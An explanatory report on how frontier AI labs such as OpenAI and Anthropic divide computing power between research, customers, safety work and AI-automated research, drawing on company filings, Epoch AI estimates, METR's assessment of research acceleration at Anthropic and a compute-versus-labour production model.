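# How AI labs divide computing power between research, customers and safety, and the case for reporting it

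## What do AI labs use computing power for, and why do the uses compete?

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Nearly everything a lab does requires computing power, or compute, which is the processing capacity of specialised chips housed by the hundred thousand in data centres. Labs use compute to build their next models, to serve the people and businesses using their current ones, and to test whether models are dangerous. A lab's compute split is the share of its compute that goes to each use over a stated period. Outsiders know little about this split, though it affects both how fast AI advances and how much of the existing technology reaches people who could use it.

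Labs have to divide compute because it is physical, and a chip that is training a model cannot serve customers at the same time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. The other two can be copied, so many teams can use the same dataset or algorithm at once.

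### How to measure compute

The industry measures computing power in four ways. One is to count operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. This suits a finite job like training a model. Analysts often express the size of a whole fleet of chips as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022. Data-centre builders measure computing power in gigawatts of electrical power, and accountants measure it in dollars.

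Converting between these measures requires some assumptions. OpenAI reported about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, gives the figures needed to convert this into chips. One H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, needs about 1,453 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s, counting one H100 as 1,979 trillion operations a second on low-precision (8-bit) numbers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for each newer one. Together those 2.48 chips need 4,240 watts and do the work of 4.01 H100s, or about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Renting them for a year at $2 an hour each, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the 2024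 price, would cost a little over $31 billion.

Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older, less efficient chips, gives a central estimate of 1.74 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range is wide even though OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its power capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

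### One model, from first experiment to customer

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. The chips compute the model's output on a piece of data, measure the error, and work backwards through the model to adjust each parameter a little. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, without changing its parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and inference takes about two, but inference recurs every time anyone uses the model.

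Researchers start by training many small models to compare designs or mixtures of data, then extrapolate the results to the size they plan to build. Anthropic has a Science of Scaling team for this. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes the team's purpose as reducing uncertainty before the lab spends the compute. Some experiments are themselves large. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that labs also train whole models that they never release.

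Labs also make some of their training data. An existing model writes practice problems, worked solutions or computer code, and researchers select from the results to train the next model. Producing this synthetic data uses inference, although customers don't see the data.

Pre-training then runs the new model through a vast body of text and other material, much of it from the internet. Here the operations mount up. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁴. Denain and Wu turn such totals into money with a simple formula:

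cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves. If each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second (for 16-bit numbers, which run at half the 8-bit rate), utilisation is 25 per cent and a chip-hour costs $2, the run needs about 10 million chip-hours and costs about $20 million. Ten thousand chips would finish it in six weeks.

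The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called it "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function" in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Producing the attempts uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for this stage. At 10 per cent utilisation instead of 25, the same number of operations takes two and a half times as many chip-hours. A lab's division of computing power can therefore look rather different when measured in operations than in dollars. Pre-training and the later stages together make up the final training run, which produces the released model.

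Before release, and often during training, staff test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They give it thousands of questions and simulated tasks, and may use other models to simulate attacks or grade the replies. Most of this testing is inference. Safety research, the wider effort to make models less likely to cause serious harm, sometimes needs training runs too, for instance to test whether a new method removes a harmful tendency. Those runs need the same kind of chips as capability research, the work of making models stronger.

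Once the lab releases the model, it runs many copies at once for paying and free users. This external inference continues for as long as the model is in service, and the computing power it uses depends on how many people use the model and how much work they give it. An agent, a model that works through a long task with tools such as a code editor or a browser, can process far more tokens in an afternoon than a chatbot does in one reply.

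### Inference that serves research

The split between training and inference therefore doesn't match the split between research and customers. Labs use a good deal of inference for research when they generate synthetic data and run reinforcement learning, and internal use adds more. Internal use means running models, including unreleased ones, for the lab's own staff and research. Rao said that if Anthropic's employees stopped using the models, the company could use the freed compute to serve "billions of dollars of revenue".

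Part of that internal use is AI research automation, in which AI systems do the work of developing AI. An agent reads earlier results, writes the code for an experiment, runs it and reports what happened. Both the agent and the experiment use compute. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said in a video for investors that adapting Claude, the company's model, to a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. He said that in 2026 one of the company's models had Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help (quoted in Willison, 2026).

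Research compute covers experiments, data generation and training. Denain and Wu's figures for it don't list safety work separately, so the total includes it. Whether a lab counts an agent's hours as research or as internal use depends on its accounting.

### Why the uses compete

A lab must order chips long before it knows how many it will need, which makes it difficult to avoid hard choices by holding spare ones. Nobody can buy a gigawatt of compute and take delivery the next week, as Rao put it, and Anthropic plans one to two years ahead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that his company considers the models it expects in six, twelve and eighteen months and the demand they will bring. Forecasts that far ahead easily go wrong in a fast-growing business. In eighteen months, sales multiply by 5.6 if they grow by 10 per cent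 a month and by 12.4 if they grow by 15 per cent.

Misjudging how much computing power to buy is dangerous because the sums are so large. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing shows $417 billion of contracts that begin in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to twenty years, and a further $125 billion to $150 billion that begin between 2028 and 2031. By the end of June 2026, the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stressed the risk that Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time. Rao says that a lab that buys too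 much goes out of business, and one that buys too little can neither serve its customers nor stay at the frontier.

Labs can get some computing power faster by renting it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent data-centre capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. The first chips were to be available that same month, and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. Willison quotes these terms from SpaceX's prospectus. Deals like this ease the constraint if someone else has already built a data centre and has spare capacity.

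Brockman has said repeatedly that the world will not have enough compute. At a conference reported in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, he said that perhaps 10 to 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Brockman has good reason to talk up demand, since he has data centres to finance. But the labs have also acted as though they were short of compute. OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close Sora, a video app that used a great deal of it, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) described all the frontier companies as lacking processing power for both research and commercial work. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left in January 2026 after the company repeatedly turned down requests for more resources, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The American Bazaar.

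The shortage of computing power still depends on what labs are willing to pay and to charge. The world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s when Epoch AI published *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, and OpenAI was using only 10 to 15 per cent of operational supply at the end of 2025. A lab could bid more for other companies' chips. It could also reduce the number of chips it needs for its users by charging them more or limiting free use. A lab that takes compute from research to serve customers has decided against those alternatives.

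### How far chips can move between uses

Most AI chips can do both training and inference, and Anthropic describes its compute as one pool, but moving work between different kinds of chips isn't easy. Each family of chips needs its own software, which Brown called expensive and difficult to build, and Anthropic spent years on a system that assigns each job to a suitable chip. Designers also tailor models to particular hardware. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, a chip analyst, gives the example of a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that suits Nvidia's H100 generation but runs poorly on Google's chips.

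The location of chips also limits what they can be used for. A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, usually at one site. Inference can run on small groups of chips in many places, so chips spread across many sites may serve customers well but be of little use for pre-training, though they could still produce synthetic data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to labs' models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI notes that the lab may be unable to switch those chips to research.

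The uses compete less when customer demand is low. A lab with enough chips for the busiest hour has spare ones at night, which it can use for synthetic data and reinforcement learning because nobody is waiting for the output. Denain and Wu mention that research chips also sit idle between experiments or after a job fails. A lab that uses this idle time well gets more work out of its fleet without taking chips from any team.

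### The decision each quarter

A hypothetical lab starts a quarter with its number of chips largely settled by earlier contracts. Its sales team forecasts demand, its research teams submit proposals, and its staff want enough access to the best models to work quickly. If they are arguing over 100 megawatts, that is about 95,000 H100-equivalents by the conversion above. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, using them for the full three months is worth roughly $400 million.

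Chips used to serve customers bring in money soon. By Forlini's account, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. Research offers a later and less certain return. It may produce a better model, or what Brown calls a compute multiplier, a discovery that lets the lab do the same work with fewer chips. With a fourfold multiplier, a training run that would have needed 100 units of compute needs 25, which leaves more for every use. The benefit of safety work is harder to express in dollars, since much of it is harm that does not happen.

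Labs divide computing power partly by rule and partly by argument. Anthropic held daily meetings on allocation, according to *Krishna Rao* (2026), an interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best. Rao said that each team explains what it would do with the compute, and that the company weighs the returns and can change the allocation at fairly short notice. Anthropic keeps a minimum for model development and will not go below it, even when that makes customers harder to serve. Brockman told Kim that allocation causes the most intense conversations inside OpenAI.

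When OpenAI's image generator became a craze in March 2025, the company moved "a bunch of compute from research" to keep the product running for customers, Brockman said in a video that December, quoted in The Star's *Sam Altman's cringe AI thirst trap says a lot about the future* (2025). He called the decision very painful, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes him describing it as "sacrificing the future for the present".

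## How much goes to research and how much to customers?

Labs rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so analysts infer it from company accounts, press reports and estimates of what individual training runs cost. Research seems to have taken between half and three quarters of compute spending at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, and at Anthropic in 2025. The percentages below are shares of dollars spent, and the sources do not separate safety work from other research.

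| Lab and period | Research | Customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0bn (74%) | $1.8bn (26%) | Investor documents seen by journalists |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn (60%) | $2.7bn (40%) | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62%, including internal use and free users | at most 38%, paying customers only | Registration statement |
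| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73%, including internal use and free users | at most 27%, paying customers only | Registration statement |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m (79%) | $38m (21%) | Prospectus |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m (95%) | $9m (5%) | Prospectus |

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how analysts build such figures. Epoch AI started from reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute. The reports also listed $1 billion of research compute, amortised (recorded in instalments) over "multiple years", so OpenAI's actual research spending that year was larger. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from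 research, so Epoch AI combined the two into one research total of $5 billion. Adding inference brings the total to $6.8 billion, or about $7 billion.

The guess about amortisation has little effect on the result. If OpenAI had recorded the full cost in a single year, research would come to $4 billion, or 69 per cent of the total. If it had spread the cost over three years, research would come to $6 billion, or 77 per cent.

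The spending figures are less certain. OpenAI showed the documents to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year are projections. Epoch AI checked the totals against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Compute spending of about $6 billion fits the company's large losses, and inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave a plausible margin of about half. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, so serving everyone who used OpenAI's models took more compute than OpenAI paid for.

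Epoch AI next estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs. It looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the end of March 2025, since a model comes out some months after the lab pays for its training. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the data centre than about the number of operations, so it multiplied chips by time by price:

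- 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, judging partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona
- 90 to 165 days of training
- $1.50 to $3 for each chip-hour

The middle of each range (the geometric mean) gives about 63,000 chips running for 122 days at $2.12 per chip-hour, or roughly $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars. It estimated that GPT-4o needed between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the middle of that range works out at about $50 million. The ranges for the remaining models are wider, and for Sora Turbo, a video model, the high estimate is a hundred times the low one.

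The final training runs cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of spending on research compute. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that, so an error in its estimate could change the total considerably. But even if every input to that estimate is at the top of its range, the GPT-4.5 run cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research total. The rest of the research compute spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

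Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute spending roughly evenly between research and inference, again based on reported figures. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of around $17 billion, with a little over $8 billion each for research and inference. By this estimate, research spending grew by about two thirds in a year, while inference spending more than quadrupled.

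Research did not lose chips when its share fell, because OpenAI's total fleet grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If research had half the chips as well as half the money, it ended 2025 with about 870,000, more than twice as many as the whole company had a year earlier.

### Final training runs at other labs

Denain and Wu tested whether final runs are also a small part of research at labs other than OpenAI. They could do this because two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Both labs also publish most of their models, which makes the training runs easier to estimate.

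Denain and Wu compared each lab's spending on research compute over a year with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. To estimate the cost of the final training runs, the researchers converted computing operations into dollars and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilisation and chip prices. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI.

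MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Denain and Wu could say only that training one of them, Hailuo 02, probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 per cent. That figure is too low, because the research total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's research total covers only fees to outside computing companies. Counting research on machines that Z.ai owns would lower its share.

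Measured in operations, the final runs would look larger, because chips stand idle more often during experiments.

Denain and Wu also considered whether labs behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what has worked elsewhere. If so, these labs would put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three labs are too few to settle the question. The finding that final runs use a minority of research compute is better supported, since it holds for labs whose research budgets differ by a factor of more than 20. Judging a lab's research effort by the size of its released models therefore misses most of that effort.

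### Anthropic's accounts

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 split from reporting by The Information. In December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information reported that training had taken $4.1 billion, and Epoch AI counted all of this as research compute. It estimated inference compute from Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. The margin was 40 per cent, so those costs were 60 per cent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, which Epoch AI counted as inference compute. Research therefore accounts for 60 per cent of research and inference compute combined. Epoch AI calls these figures "somewhat speculative", because nobody outside Anthropic knew exactly how the company had drawn up its accounts.

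Better evidence came on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan used the filing to calculate that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026.

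Published totals reproduce the 2026 figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the six months to June, along with the expense in its title. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, drew the margin from the same filing. If 85 per cent is the gross margin for those six months, the cost of revenue was the other 15 per cent, or $2.44 billion. The limit is then:

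cost of revenue ÷ compute and infrastructure expense = $2.44bn ÷ $8.945bn = 27 per cent

This is an upper limit because cost of revenue usually includes costs besides compute, such as payment fees and customer support. If those came to $400 million, for example, paying customers would account for 23 per cent of compute spending. The figure could also be too low, because the expense line covers "infrastructure" as well as compute, and removing anything unrelated to computing from that line would raise the customers' share.

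Gan says the remaining 73 per cent or more includes research, model development, internal use and free users. If free users took, say, 10 per cent of compute, Anthropic could be using up to 37 per cent to serve people outside the company. Gan accepts that the true research share could be well below 73 per cent for this reason.

For 2025, Gan's limit of 38 per cent is slightly lower than the 40 per cent that follows from Epoch AI's figures. They can't both be exactly right, but the gap is small for an estimate made from press reports before the year had ended. The accounts also lend some support to Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for research and inference. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches technology businesses, gives compute and infrastructure expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which would leave about $2.4 billion for the last three. That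 is plausible, because it falls between the average of about $1.5 billion for the earlier quarters and the figure of about $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic does not seem to run the company by these percentages. In parts of its registration statement quoted by Gan, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says that it plans and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". But to calculate a gross margin, Anthropic's accountants still have to assign some of the pool's cost to paying customers, and the 27 per cent depends on how they do it. If a chip is used for customers by day and research at night, they could assign its full cost to customers, or only the cost of the hours that customers used.

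Anthropic also says in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, and describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company sells less inference than customers would buy so that it can keep compute for research. This agrees with Krishna Rao's account of a protected minimum of compute for model development. If Gan is right, Anthropic would keep its large research share even if more customers were waiting.

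### When spending and chips diverge

A week after the first filing, Anthropic added its results for the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss. Sacra puts compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion for the quarter, 77 per cent more than in the second.

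Anthropic's stock of chips probably did not grow that fast. The company attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than compute under long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) compares the loss with an operating profit of $974 million three months earlier. If the short-term compute cost twice the usual price, a guess made only for illustration, Anthropic's usable compute grew by about a third.

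Such price differences can distort a split measured by spending. A lab might serve customers on expensive chips rented short-term and do its research on cheaper ones reserved years before. Customers would then have a larger share of the spending than of the chips. If the lab did the opposite, spending would overstate research's share of the chips.

The ratio of revenue to compute expense doesn't show how the split between research and customers changes from quarter to quarter, although companies report both figures. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Sacra warns that the expense includes research, so the ratio does not establish a gross margin. A fall in the ratio could come from more expensive chips, lower prices for customers or a bigger research programme. Extending Gan's limit to the third quarter would require the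 cost of revenue.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Analysts have estimated how much compute three other large labs use, but not how those labs divide it. Epoch AI gives these figures for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Lab | Central estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
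| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The other three labs together had about 3.2 million, compared with 2.9 million for OpenAI and Anthropic. The published splits therefore leave out slightly more than half of the five labs' compute.

Google and Meta are hard to study because their AI labs are parts of much larger companies. Epoch AI's intervals are wide mainly because it doesn't know how the parent companies divide their chips between the labs, customers who rent computing capacity and other AI applications. Estimating a split inside Google DeepMind would also require deciding who the lab's customers are. For instance, when Google's search engine shows an answer written by a DeepMind model, an analyst could assign the inference to either the lab or the search business.

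SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, filed its own prospectus in May 2026. The passage Willison quotes describes how the company uses compute but doesn't say how much goes to each use. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at the Colossus II site. It was also renting some capacity there and at another site to outside companies, including Anthropic, whose contract runs until May 2029. The chips Anthropic rents count towards Anthropic's compute, and Anthropic decides how to use them. They serve neither SpaceX's research nor the users of SpaceX's models.

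OpenAI may be the next lab to provide firmer figures. Stock-market listing documents have been the best source on compute spending so far, and OpenAI is expected to list in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

### Level and trend

Labs with few customers spend nearly all their compute budget on research. Z.ai, which had revenue of only $27 million in the first half of 2025, spent 20 times as much on research compute as on inference. At OpenAI, the customers' share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025, as one would expect when a lab's sales grow.

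Anthropic's figures moved in the opposite direction. The upper limit on paying customers' share of computing power fell from 38 to 27 per cent while sales rose sharply. The share itself may not have fallen, because the real figure for 2025 could have been well under 38 per cent. Epoch AI's separate estimate of 40 per cent makes that less likely, although it also relies on a reported gross margin.

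This is probably because Anthropic began to earn far more from each dollar it spent serving customers. By Epoch AI's figures, it spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 and took in $4.5 billion of revenue, or about $1.70 for each dollar spent. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion on a cost of revenue of $2.44 billion, or about $6.70 for each dollar. More efficient models, better chips and customers willing to pay more could all have contributed. Most of Anthropic's additional compute spending went to uses other than serving customers.

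OpenAI's half and Anthropic's 27 per cent differ partly because they are defined differently. OpenAI's inference serves around a billion people, including free users, whom Anthropic's limit excludes. OpenAI's customer share would be lower under Anthropic's definition, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate by how much.

Both labs have increased their spending on everything other than paying customers, whether the percentages rose or fell. Anthropic spent at least $6.5 billion this way in the first half of 2026, compared with an estimated $4.1 billion on research in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The $6.5 billion includes the cost of serving free users and of running models for Anthropic's own staff and research agents.

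## How much goes to automating AI research, and why does that share matter?

Labs use part of the compute they keep back from customers to run AI systems that help build the next AI systems. This share matters because its effects accumulate: a better training method lets every later training run use less compute or produce a stronger model, while answering a customer's question has no such lasting effect. If the effect is large, a lab could make much faster progress by moving a few per cent of its chips to automating research, and outsiders might not notice until the next release.

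### Agents and their experiments

Research agents use compute both for their own inference and for the experiments they launch, and the two amounts can differ enormously. An agent might write the code for a training run in ten minutes, and the run might then occupy a thousand chips for a week.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the cost of one project that agents carried out almost alone. They looked for a way to have a weak model reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. That is about $22.50 for each hour of agent time, enough to rent about 11 H100s at $2 an hour each. Anthropic doesn't say how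 much of the $18,000 went to the agents' inference and how much to the experiments they launched. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where each experiment would be much more expensive.

Only one published figure covers the whole company, and its meaning is in doubt. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Implicator, another news outlet, interprets the same 12 per cent as the share of AI-driven research that went to safety. Even if EconoTimes is right, it is unclear whether the figure includes the agents' experiments.

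### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic has published a clearer measurement of how much of its research work AI does, though it counts work rather than computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* came out in September 2026, together with data on the oversight of agents and on the company's compute split, which the next section covers. The measurement uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human intervention. At the levels in between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, for example, a model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

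In August 2026 Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report says Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned a level. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none had reached AL5.

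The rise in six months is striking, even allowing for one Claude model having graded the work of others. But the 26 per cent does not translate directly into speed. If AI handled a quarter of the staff's workload entirely and changed nothing else, they would have time for only about a third more work. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly argues that having AI do 90 per cent of the work can be worth far less than having staff who work ten times as fast.

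In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people in its research teams about how much AI helps them. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, was little use as evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

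### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then saw better evidence at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic showed them data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, training compute, staffing and its own use of AI, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

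METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear right answers) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed its uncertainty and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's older scores understated what its models could do, which would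 make the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Including unreleased models changes this estimate considerably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of recent internal models make that reading hard to defend. The best evidence for the acceleration therefore comes from systems that nobody outside the labs can test.

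METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thought that other factors probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which attributed the gains the company could identify to human research and said it had interviewed the people responsible. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

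METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic just trained bigger models, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic had many more chips for experiments.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say what kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the AECI analysis behind the doubled pace, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of the increase to AI.

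METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member discussed a job at Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

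Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document and considered a higher figure plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

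The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

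### Does compute limit automation?

A lab can run more copies of an AI researcher fairly cheaply, but each copy needs chips to test its ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding researchers will soon stop helping. Economists describe the problem with a production function:

Y = (aC^r + (1−a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the rate of research output, C is compute for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent r sets how easily one can replace the other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and the further r falls below zero, the more each depends on the other. Setting C and L to 1 at the start and a to 0.5, a lab that multiplies its labour by ten without adding compute gets these results:

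| r | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 times | no limit |
| close to 0 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| −0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

For r = −1, ten times the labour multiplies output by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 1.8. Even an infinite number of researchers could reduce only the second term to zero, so output could never more than double. As r approaches 0, the function approaches the square root of C × L, and ten times the labour multiplies output by the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

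In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the labs' mix of compute and staff responded to relative prices. In their baseline model, the two were good substitutes, with an elasticity of about 2.6, equivalent to r of about 0.6. Their second model assumed that research depends on the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of the best current models. As those models grow, the same chips allow fewer such experiments. On this assumption, the elasticity was close to zero, and extra researchers without extra chips would achieve almost nothing.

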